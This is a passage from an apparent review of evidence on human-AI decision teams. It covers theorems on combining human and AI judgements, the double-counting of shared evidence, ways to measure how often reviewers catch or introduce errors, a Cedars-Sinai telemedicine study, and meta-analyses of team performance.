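A team that beats both its members cannot improve on the unaided human for every type of case. In the third row, the average error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 grades when the doctor starts using the AI.

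The proofs assume that, on each type of case, the team's error lies somewhere between the human's and the AI's. This excludes discussions that lead to a better answer than either side had alone. The assumption can also fail if the types are too broad. If the doctor and the AI each misjudge 20% of type 1 patients, but not the same ones, someone who is good at telling which of them is right could beat both on that type.

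In practice, people rarely know which type of case they are facing, so they must rely on how confident each side seems. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that confidence cannot guarantee a good choice, even when it is accurate. They consider yes-or-no questions on which the human and the AI each give a probability of "yes". Both are *calibrated*, meaning that when they say 90%, the answer is "yes" 90% of the time. They show that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a decision will, for some set of cases, do worse than the *less* accurate of the human and the AI, unless the rule practically always follows the same one.

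A small invented example shows how this can happen.

| Cases | Human's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 30 | 90% | 40% | No |
| 30 | 40% | 90% | No |
| 20 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

Suppose a human and an AI each estimate the probability that the answer is "yes". Each gives 90% in 300 cases, of which 270 are "yes", and 40% in 50 cases, of which 20 are "yes", so both are perfectly calibrated. Each is right in 300 of the 350 cases, or 86%. But following the more confident one gives only 270 right answers, or 77%, and so does averaging the two probabilities. An answer given with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time overall, but never when the other one disagrees. The team could learn from records of past cases that the answer is "yes" whenever the two probabilities match and "no" whenever they differ, which is enough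 to get every case right.

The theorem allows one exception. If a calibrated person is completely certain, following them is always safe. This supports letting the AI decide and having the human override only obvious mistakes, much as in Meehl's broken-leg case. Being 95% sure is not enough, because the person may be right less often than that in the cases where the AI disagrees.

Peng and colleagues describe what a rule can guarantee, so their result does not imply that most teams do badly. It also applies only to rules that use just the two probabilities. Campagner and colleagues avoid it by letting the final decision depend on details of the case. There are two ways to avoid the result with rules that rely on probabilities. One is for the human and the AI to make errors independently, which nobody can ensure if both look at the same evidence. The other is to learn from past cases how their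 answers relate to each other and to the truth.

### Learning how to combine the answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, took the second route. They had 145 people sort blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same 4,800 pictures. Neither side saw the other's answers. A statistical model then used pictures with known labels to estimate how accurate each side was, how its confidence related to its accuracy, and how closely the two sides' judgements were related. It used these estimates to label new pictures.

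The researchers set an unusual standard for success, requiring a human paired with a program to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of programs. This is usually harder than beating a single human and a single program, but many mixed pairs did it. The correlation between human and machine judgements was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. A less accurate human could therefore be a better partner for a program than a second, more accurate program.

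Confidence and knowledge of typical mistakes both helped. On the most heavily blurred pictures, mixed pairs were right 63.6% of the time when the model used only the two labels, and 74.8% when it also used both sides' confidence and allowed for the categories each side tended to mix up. But mixed pairs succeeded only when the human and the program were similarly accurate. If the gap in accuracy was more than fairly small, the more accurate side did better with a partner of its own kind. The researchers calculated that there would still be a limit on this gap even if human and machine judgements were entirely unrelated.

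A simpler method has since worked with language models. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models two versions of a study's summary, one real and one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models were slightly more accurate than the humans. When the researchers weighted each answer by confidence, adding a human improved every team of one, two or three models. Without the confidence ratings, the benefit was no longer reliable.

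Yáñez and colleagues left out stronger models because humans can add little to a model that far outperforms them. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so their result does not show that the same people would improve a current model's answers.

Shi and colleagues used newer models and included a similar method among their rules, with much less success. One possible reason is that the two successful studies trained and tested their programs on the same kind of task, while Shi and colleagues pooled training items from six datasets and applied the resulting rule to all eight. A pooled rule can easily miss that humans are better at one task and worse at another. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the theory, because a program has to learn how human and AI errors relate on the specific task.

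### Counting the same evidence twice

In most workplaces, a person combines the answers in their head. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model what happens when that person makes one particular mistake. They start by splitting the benefit of seeing the AI's answer into two parts:

benefit = value of the new information − penalty for misusing it

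The AI's effect on a person's decisions has two parts: the gain an ideal decision-maker would get from the AI's answer, given what the person already knows, and the loss from the real person falling short of that ideal. If the loss is larger than the gain, the person would do better without the AI.

The value of the AI's answer depends heavily on the evidence behind it. In the paper's example, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each raise the alarm for 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. After a single alarm, the chance that the patient is sick is 6.5%. If both raise the alarm and they rely on separate evidence, the chance is 83%.

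Now suppose that the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and always raises the alarm for the same patients. The second alarm adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. But a doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will believe it is 83%. This mistake of counting shared evidence twice is called *correlation neglect*.

Amin and colleagues define *information overlap* as the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. It may cause error overlap, but the two are different, since two people can read the same X-ray and make different mistakes. They argue that information overlap depends mainly on the field of work and stays about the same as AI improves, as long as the AI keeps using the same kinds of sources.

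They then ask who does best as the AI gets more precise, assuming that the human always neglects the overlap. The answer depends on the amount of overlap. The paper's formulas give the following ranges for a human whose own evidence is as precise as the background knowledge that everyone starts with. An AI precision of 1 means that the AI's evidence is as precise as the human's.

| Information overlap | Human alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
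|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | AI precision below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Middle (67%) | AI precision below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | AI precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is below 50%, most of the AI's evidence is new to the human, so even a weak AI helps. Above 50%, a weak AI mostly repeats what the human already knows and makes them overconfident, so they are better off working alone until the AI improves. Above a second limit, 75% in this example, the team is never the best option, and the human should work alone until the AI becomes more precise, then hand the work over entirely.

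At every level of overlap in the table, a sufficiently precise AI does best alone. Its answer already includes much of what the human knows, and the human makes it worse by counting the shared information twice. In this model, removing the human helps only because the human doesn't allow for the overlap correctly. A human who did would never do worse for seeing the AI's answer, and the AI alone would never beat the two together.

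These ranges apply to estimates of a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, where large errors count for much more than small ones. The same pattern plausibly holds for right-or-wrong decisions, but the exact limits would differ.

### Whether the AI alone eventually wins

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as AI improves, provided that people do not get better at using it. They leave such learning to future research, but it would delay the point at which the AI should work alone.

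Under the right conditions, people can quickly learn when to trust an AI. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answers to 50 simple visual questions, along with its confidence in each answer, and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. Participants found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. When the AI was systematically overconfident, their judgments were correct 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. Participants did almost equally well with an underconfident AI. They had more trouble with an AI that was more often wrong when it was more confident. By the researchers' criterion, 44% of that group failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% of each of the other groups.

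Without feedback, people seem to learn very little from experience about which AI to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Some assistants had always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. When they weren't told the answer, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

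The assumption that people do not learn is therefore reasonable for jobs where people never find out which answers were right, or find out only months later, but too pessimistic for jobs with quick and reliable feedback.

Even good feedback might not teach people the right lesson. The person in Amin and colleagues' model already knows exactly how reliable the AI is, but doesn't notice how much of its evidence they have already used. Similarly, a doctor might learn over the years that an AI is right 90% of the time and still treat its reading of a shared X-ray as an independent second opinion. Neither experiment tested whether people can learn to notice this overlap. In Li and Steyvers' study, participants could not have had useful evidence of their own, because they were asked which colour had more dots in pictures that contained equal numbers of each.

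The AI alone is certain to become the best option only if it also has access to enough evidence. In the model, the AI alone can be the best option only when its information is more precise than the human's. If much of what matters is available only to the human, such as how a patient moves or what a relative said in the corridor, the AI may never reach that point, however well it uses the evidence it has. New sensors or better records could give the AI more of that evidence.

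Amin and colleagues leave out the cost of the human's time, which counts against consulting a person. As an AI takes in more of what a person knows, the remaining benefit of consulting them shrinks, and it can fall below the cost of their time even if they use the AI perfectly.

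## Measuring the two rates

An organisation needs records of real cases to measure its catch rate and introduction rate. For each case, it needs to record the AI's output, the final decision and the right answer. If possible, it should also record what the person would have answered without the AI.

People's reports of the AI's mistakes are a poor substitute for this record. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, read feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. In the survey after each visit, they reported an AI error only 0.5% of the time, but when they left the study, 10 of 18 agreed that the AI's feedback had contained errors. Having to write an explanation for each error reported after a visit may have discouraged them.

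The judges who determine the right answer should not know which answer is the AI's and which is the final decision. They should read both in the same format and in random order. The physicians who compared the Nigerian plans tended to be harsher on whichever plan they read first. In the first weeks, a software fault always put the plan written without AI help first, so the researchers excluded those ratings. Even with the labels hidden, the physicians guessed which plan had AI help somewhat more often than chance, and they tended to prefer the plan they believed had it. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

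Researchers should count caught and introduced errors separately, because a change in overall accuracy could come from either.

### Choosing a design

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers first, then sees the AI's output | Each change of mind | What people do when they see the output first |
| Human sees the AI's output first | Both rates, in the way many workplaces operate | What the person would have answered alone |
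| Random groups with and without the AI's output | The effect of showing the output | Which individual decisions it changed |
| AI runs silently beside existing practice | How the human alone and the AI alone do on the same cases | How people respond to the AI |
| Planted errors | The catch rate for errors that are normally rare | The AI's real error rate |

Asking people to answer before seeing the AI's output gives the fullest record, but it also changes their behaviour. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's output along with the image, and the other saw it only after answering. Those who answered first rarely changed their answers, and they agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong. This raises both the catch rate and the introduction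 rate, so neither would apply in a workplace where people see the AI's output first. Collecting the unaided answers in a separate session weeks earlier, as in the colonoscopy study, avoids this problem but mixes real changes of mind with ordinary inconsistency.

Researchers can calculate both rates even if people see the AI's output before answering on their own, because neither rate depends on the unaided answer. But researchers then cannot tell why an error got through. A reviewer who approves a wrong diagnosis may have trusted the AI too much, or might have made the same mistake alone.

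Randomly choosing the cases in which a person sees the AI's recommendation helps to separate the AI's influence from agreement that would have happened anyway. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) used each arrested person's age and criminal history to predict whether they would miss court or be arrested again. Its predictions led to a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases. According to the paper's counts, the judge's decision differed from it in 24% of those cases and 30% of the others. Seeing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by only about 6 percentage points, from about 70% to 76%.

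Running the AI without showing its output provides a similar baseline. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a trial of AI Consult, a tool built on the language model GPT-4o that warns clinicians about possible mistakes. In 15 clinics run by the Kenyan company Penda Health, 57 clinicians could see the warnings. For another 49, the tool only recorded the warnings it would have shown. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, the most serious kind. Clinicians who saw no warnings resolved about as many as those who did, so the tool could not be credited with every warning resolved in the first group.

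A silent run also raises an ethical problem. One patient in the silent group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after the tool produced several red warnings that the clinician could not see. Before starting a silent run, an organisation should decide whether somebody will read the most serious warnings and act on them.

Planting known errors gives researchers more errors to count, but people may check differently if errors become more common than usual or look artificial.

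### How many cases are enough

A good AI makes few errors, so even a large study may contain too few to measure the catch rate precisely. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, 2,000 cases contain about 20 errors. If the reviewer catches 10 of them, the observed catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. Narrowing the interval to 40% to 60% takes about 100 AI errors, which requires about 10,000 cases, or 100,000 if the AI is wrong only 0.1% of the time.

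The introduction rate has a much larger denominator, but it must also be measured more precisely. Suppose the same reviewer introduces errors into 10 of the 1,980 correct outputs, an observed rate of 0.5% with an interval from about 0.3% to 0.9%. For a reviewer who catches half of this AI's errors, the break-even limit is also about 0.5%, so the study cannot show whether the reviewer helps or harms.

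It is easier to test whether the reviewer makes any net difference than to measure each rate precisely. *McNemar's test* uses only the cases where either the AI's output or the final decision is right, but not both. These are the caught and introduced errors. If the reviewer has no net effect, each such case is equally likely to be one or the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(caught − introduced)² ÷ (caught + introduced)

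A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists caught 203 errors and introduced 249, which gives 46² ÷ 452, or 4.7. This suggests that the net increase in errors was not due to chance. The test assumes that the cases are independent, but the same radiologists read the same set of scans. If a few difficult scans misled most of them, the evidence is weaker than it appears. An analysis that accounts for repeated readers and scans would be better.

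With small counts, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is safer. A reviewer who catches 10 errors and introduces 5 appears to be doing well, but 15 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 30% of the time. At least 12 of the 15 cases would have to be catches to pass the usual 5% threshold.

Judging every case can be expensive. If the only question is whether the reviewer improves on the AI, judges need to check only the cases where the final decision differs from the AI's output. In the other cases, the decision and the output are either both right or both wrong.

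The catch rate is harder to measure because the errors the reviewer missed are all among the unchanged outputs. In the example with 2,000 cases, there are 10 missed errors among nearly 2,000 unchanged outputs. A judge who checked one in ten of those outputs would expect to find one error. Researchers could then count the catches exactly and still have almost no idea what share of the AI's errors the reviewer caught.

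### Outcomes seen for only some decisions

The decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. If an AI flags a possible cancer and the doctor orders a biopsy, the biopsy shows whether the AI was right. If the doctor dismisses the warning, there may be no biopsy, and a missed cancer may never appear in the data as an introduced error. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. Leaving out the cases without a known answer can make the introduction rate look much lower than it is.

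In the bail study, nobody can observe what a person who had to post cash bail would have done if released without it, so the researchers cannot count how often the judge required bail unnecessarily. Random assignment still lets them compare how often this happened with and without the PSA's recommendation.

Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each would stay out of trouble if released. The judge releases 600 of these people in the group without the recommendation and 570 in the group with it. Whatever the unknown number is, the judge must have required bail unnecessarily from 30 more people in the second group. The researchers can also see which releases led to a new arrest in both groups, so they can calculate the whole difference in errors. In the actual study, they found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy with and without the recommendation.

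The researchers could only estimate a range for the PSA acting alone. Cases where the PSA and the judge agreed do not affect the comparison, because both were right or both were wrong. Where the PSA recommended bail and the judge released the person, the outcome is known. The outcome of release is unknown where the PSA recommended it but the judge required bail, which happened in 89 of the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the recommendation. One end of the range assumes that all 89 people would have been arrested again if released, and the other assumes that none would have been.

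The range was narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did, but too wide to show which was better overall. For new arrests, the judge was clearly preferable only if an unnecessary bail requirement is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. These results come from interim data, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method.

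Without random assignment, the missing outcomes are harder to deal with. A common approach is to fill them in from similar cases where the outcome is known. But *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the person deciding may have seen information that is not in the record. Two patients can look the same in the record even though the doctor had a good reason to test only one of them.

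In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show that a model's performance on tested patients may not carry over to untested ones. They trained three AI models on ECGs from patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked heart arteries. Given one tested patient who went on to need an artery opened or bypassed and one who did not, the models scored the first higher 74% to 77% of the time. Given one untested patient who had a serious heart event within 30 days and one who did not, they scored the first higher only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

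The two groups had different outcome measures, which may account for some of the gap. The researchers also explain why the models' scores could be inversely related to risk. Doctors usually test a patient with a normal-looking ECG only when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test result. A normal ECG can therefore be a sign of danger among tested patients, although it is reassuring in everyone else.

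The most direct remedy is to find out the right answer for some cases that would normally go unchecked. Abaluck and colleagues offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not a physician had ordered the tests. About 11% of the anaemia tests were positive, and both the health workers and the physicians had failed to order a test for most of those patients. Without the extra tests, these cases would have looked like correct decisions.

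Audits of an AI's warnings similarly cannot show how often the AI failed to warn when it should have. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had experts review 1,000 of AI Consult's red warnings from a later trial. The experts judged 92% of the advice to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, and considered the clinicians' response to it unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians therefore seem to have often ignored good advice.

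### When the reference standard is uncertain

Even careful judges make mistakes, and these matter most when the AI makes few errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 2,000 cases and a reviewer catches 10 of those errors without introducing any. If the judges are wrong in a random 2% of cases, they will mark about 40 of the AI's correct outputs as errors, twice the number of real errors. The reviewer rightly left those 40 alone but will seem to have missed them, so the measured catch rate falls from 50% to about 17%.

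If the judges re-examined every apparent AI error, they would remove most of the false ones. But if they re-examine only those cases, they will never find the errors that both they and the AI missed, and the AI will look better than it is. They should also re-examine a random sample of the outputs they marked as right.

Real judges often disagree far more than this example assumes. In the first Penda trial, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits, and about a quarter of the records were rated independently by two physicians. Their agreement on whether a record contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

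The result can also depend on who the judges are. In the Nigerian study, the physicians who examined the patients compared the plans written with and without AI help. For 59 patients, academic physicians also compared the plans, using only written notes and test results.

| Judges | Unassisted plans with an error | Change with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians | 63% | down 16 points |
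| Physicians who saw the patient | 93% | down 4 points, not significant |

Many of the disagreements were about patients with high blood pressure. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians in the clinic may have known from talking to the patients that stronger treatment was unlikely to work. The researchers chose these 59 patients because their plans had received high or changing ratings for harm, so the percentages do not describe a typical patient. But they show that a study using only one panel could have reached a very different conclusion. Where neither panel is clearly right, it is best to report the results for both.

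Measuring patient outcomes avoids some of this disagreement, but outcomes are slow to appear and often rare. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. Reviewers gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool, but treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose clinicians worked without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured AI Consult but was not statistically significant. The higher ratings may partly reflect more complete notes. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit for patients.

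### Reviewers who know they are being watched

People may check more carefully when they know somebody is counting their mistakes. In the first Penda trial, the share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at about 40% among those who could not. By then, Penda had made the tool faster, coached the clinicians and told each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the AI than without it in the first month and 13% lower afterwards.

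The trial cannot separate the effects of being watched, the coaching, and the faster software. The later results apply to clinicians who have all three, so a clinic that installs only the software should not expect the same results.

A study can also make people less careful. The Nigerian health workers knew that a physician would see every patient and that nobody would act on the workers' plans, so they had less reason to question bad advice. Results should be closer to everyday behaviour if a study runs for longer and scores random cases from routine work without telling reviewers in advance which ones.

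### A worked case: 461 urgent-care visits

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used routine records from an online clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group. Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat. An AI system combining machine-learning models with medical rules then suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician who could read these suggestions saw the patient by video and made the final decision.

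The study covered 461 visits in June and July 2024. The physician's decision fully matched the AI's suggestions in 262 visits and differed in some way in 199. Experienced physicians scored all 199 visits with differences and a random 85 of the others. Each of those 85 counted as about three visits in the results. This sampling was sensible because scoring took about 20 minutes per visit and the visits with differences provide most of the information.

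The judges rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' final decisions optimal in 67.1%. They gave both the same score in 67.9% of visits, scored the AI higher in 20.8%, and scored the physician higher in 11.3%. When the scores differed, the AI's was higher about two thirds of the time (96 visits against 52, in weighted counts). McNemar's statistic for these counts is about 13, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

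The published scores also make it possible to calculate the two rates. The results depend on which scores count as right.

| Scores counted as right | AI error rate | Catch rate | Introduction rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 23% | 38% | 24% | 33% |
| Optimal or reasonable | 14% | 60% | 18% | 21% |
| Anything not potentially harmful | 3% | about a third | 3% | 5% |

By all three definitions, the final decisions contained more errors than the AI's suggestions. The last row is the least certain because it is based on fewer than 20 visits in which only one of the two recommendations was potentially harmful.

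The AI's advantage also varied widely by type of visit. For urinary symptoms, the judges scored the AI higher in 41% of visits and the physician higher in 9%. For respiratory symptoms, the figures were 16% and 12%, and for vaginal symptoms they were equal. Urinary visits made up about a fifth of the total but accounted for nearly two thirds of the AI's net advantage.

#### What the study leaves uncertain

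The AI's suggestions appeared only if physicians scrolled down, and nobody recorded whether they saw them. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, called this its "major uncertainty" in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*. If most physicians never scrolled down, the study is closer to a comparison of physicians alone with an AI alone. The table would then show how their separate opinions differed, but could not show that physicians make good advice worse when they read it.

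The judges knew which recommendations came from the AI, because the AI's and the physicians' recommendations had different formats. K Health, which developed the AI, paid for the study, and its employees helped extract the data and judge the cases. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and kept control of its conclusions, although Cedars-Sinai runs the clinic as a joint venture with K Health. A bias in the AI's favour would not need to be very large to matter, because the two would have been level if the judges had scored the physician higher instead of the AI in 22 of the 148 visits with different scores.

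The scores also depended on judgement. In 114 of the 199 visits with differences, the first two judges disagreed so much that a third joined them to discuss the case. Shahriar, a physician who reviewed the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, notes that it does not report whether those discussions tended to favour the AI or the physicians. The final scores agreed well (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the judges recorded them after these discussions, so the figure probably overstates how much they would have agreed independently.

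The researchers included only types of symptom for which earlier work had found the AI accurate. They also left out 133 visits, 21% of those with complete records, because the AI was not confident enough to give full recommendations. Leaving these visits out probably made the AI look better, but it may not explain the whole gap between the AI and the physicians. If physicians did as well in those visits as in the rest, the AI would have needed optimal recommendations in only about a third of them to match the physicians overall. Errors in these visits could still have caused serious harm, because the AI was unsure whether the patient needed emergency care. The researchers did not follow up patients, so the study cannot show whether either set of recommendations led to better health.

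#### Where the physicians did better

The judges explained their scores for 111 visits where the AI and the physician scored differently and at least one was rated inadequate or potentially harmful. They preferred the AI in 71 of these visits and the physician in 40. The AI's most common advantages were ordering tests that the physician had left out and following clinical guidelines more closely, for example by not recommending antibiotics for a viral infection.

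Zeltzer and colleagues conclude that the AI was also better at spotting critical warning signs. The direct evidence is thin, since overlooked warning signs explained the AI's advantage in about five visits and the physician's in about three. The AI had a clearer lead in referring patients who needed to be seen in person. Physicians failed to refer such patients in about 17 visits where the judges preferred the AI, and the AI failed to refer them in about 7 where the judges preferred the physician.

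The physicians' most common advantage was avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department, such as for young, healthy patients with COVID-19. They also did better when patients changed their story between the chat and the video call, or when the physician could see something the AI couldn't, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. These last two reasons, which resemble Meehl's broken-leg case, account for about 12 of the 111 visits.

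## What studies of human-AI teams have found

At the Cedars-Sinai clinic, the final decisions contained more errors than the AI's suggestions. Many experiments that tested the human alone, the AI alone and the two together have had similar results. In a 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the teams did better than the humans alone but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone.

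### Averages over 106 experiments

The experiments measured performance in different units, so the review converts each result into *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores usually vary by about 10 points around the average, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower than the human or AI it was compared with. Compared with humans alone, the teams had a g of +0.64. The table compares them with the better of the human and the AI.

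| Comparisons included | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better than the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

The overall average combines two opposite results. Teams did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human, but they outperformed both the AI alone and the human alone when the human was better. These two figures would average about −0.23 if the AI had been better in 70% of the comparisons. The average could have been positive if most of the tasks had been ones that people do better.

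The review's baseline is also slightly too high. The review compares the team with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher in an experiment, and when the two are about equally good, that higher score is partly luck. This makes little difference when one is much better than the other.

In the first section's examples, the team did worse than the AI alone on the fake hotel reviews, where the AI was better than people, and did better than either alone on the bird pictures, where people were better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

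A rough calculation supports them. It assumes that human and AI errors were unrelated, and that people always kept an answer they shared with the AI. To reach the teams' scores, people would have had to choose correctly in about 86% of the bird cases where only the person or only the AI was right, but in only about 60% of such hotel cases. Always following the AI would have been correct in 69% of those hotel cases.

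The split is only a pattern across experiments, and tasks that people do well may differ in other ways, for example by making the AI's mistakes easier to see. But the seven medical studies discussed earlier fit the pattern, because the teams failed wherever the AI was more accurate than the clinicians.

Only about 10% of the comparisons involved creation tasks, in which people produced something open-ended instead of choosing from fixed options. Teams did better on these than on decision tasks, but the confidence interval for their advantage over the better of the human or the AI alone includes zero, so the review does not show that they reliably beat both. Vaccaro and colleagues think teams may do better on creation tasks because writing or drawing combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do well. An editor can also fix one wrong sentence and keep the rest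 of a draft, while somebody classifying a scan has to accept or replace the whole answer.

In the more recent *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. AI drafts revised by physicians did best, with an estimated 85% of ratings at 4 or higher, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for texts by the AI alone. The study used invented scenarios at a single hospital, and ratings of whole texts do not show how many errors the physicians removed or added.

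### Newer systems

Most of the systems in the 2024 review predate current language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review found no overall effect among the experiments from 2022 and 2023. Newer evidence does not support the interpretation that teams were improving.

*AutoAnalysis*, the automated review by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI and includes almost none of the earlier experiments. In its October 2026 results, drawn from 420 papers, teams again did better than humans alone (g = +0.53) and worse than the better of the human and the AI (g = −0.35). Excluding 8 outliers from the 54 experiments behind the second figure changes it to −0.20. The two reviews' confidence intervals overlap, so the reviews do not show that newer teams do worse than older ones.

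AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A second AI from a different developer checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are too small to rule out missed studies. The estimated gain over humans alone may also be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

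Teams in *AutoAnalysis* did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers did not correct for the number of patterns they tested, so they treat this finding as an idea for future experiments. The 2024 review had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show whether doing so helps.

Neither average is a forecast for somebody running a system in late 2026. In both reviews, over 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The researchers who ran the experiments also chose the tasks, and many measured only overall accuracy, which barely rises when a reviewer prevents a few disasters. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments used models that are no longer current.

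Splitting the results by whether the human or the AI does better alone is more useful, because an organisation can measure this for its own task. If the pattern persists, more teams will do worse than their AI alone as AI overtakes people at more tasks. People could delay this by getting better at using AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-examines the papers in the 2024 review, argues that the design of the experiments made it hard for participants to learn. If so, the averages may understate what experienced teams can do.

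### Doctors working with language models

Several medical trials have tested doctors without AI, doctors with a language model, and the model alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders, who did not know which group each answer came from, gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

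The same group then studied decisions about treatment and further tests, such as what to do about a lump found by chance in a lung. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 92 physicians five cases. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested AMIE, a medical language model from Google. Twenty clinicians read 302 difficult published cases and listed possible diagnoses, first unaided and then with search tools, either alone or together with AMIE. A list counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among its first ten entries.

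Two later trials used more structured ways for clinicians to work with AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and an AI gave separate opinions, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, up to ten difficult kidney cases. Doctors in one group answered, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer.

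| Trial | AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | AMIE | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Custom GPT | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scores measure different things, so they can only be compared within a row. In every row, doctors scored higher with the AI than without it, and the AI alone scored highest. In the management trial and *From Tool to Teammate*, however, the difference between the AI alone and doctors using it was not statistically significant. In the first diagnosis trial, the 2-point gain from GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that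 this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

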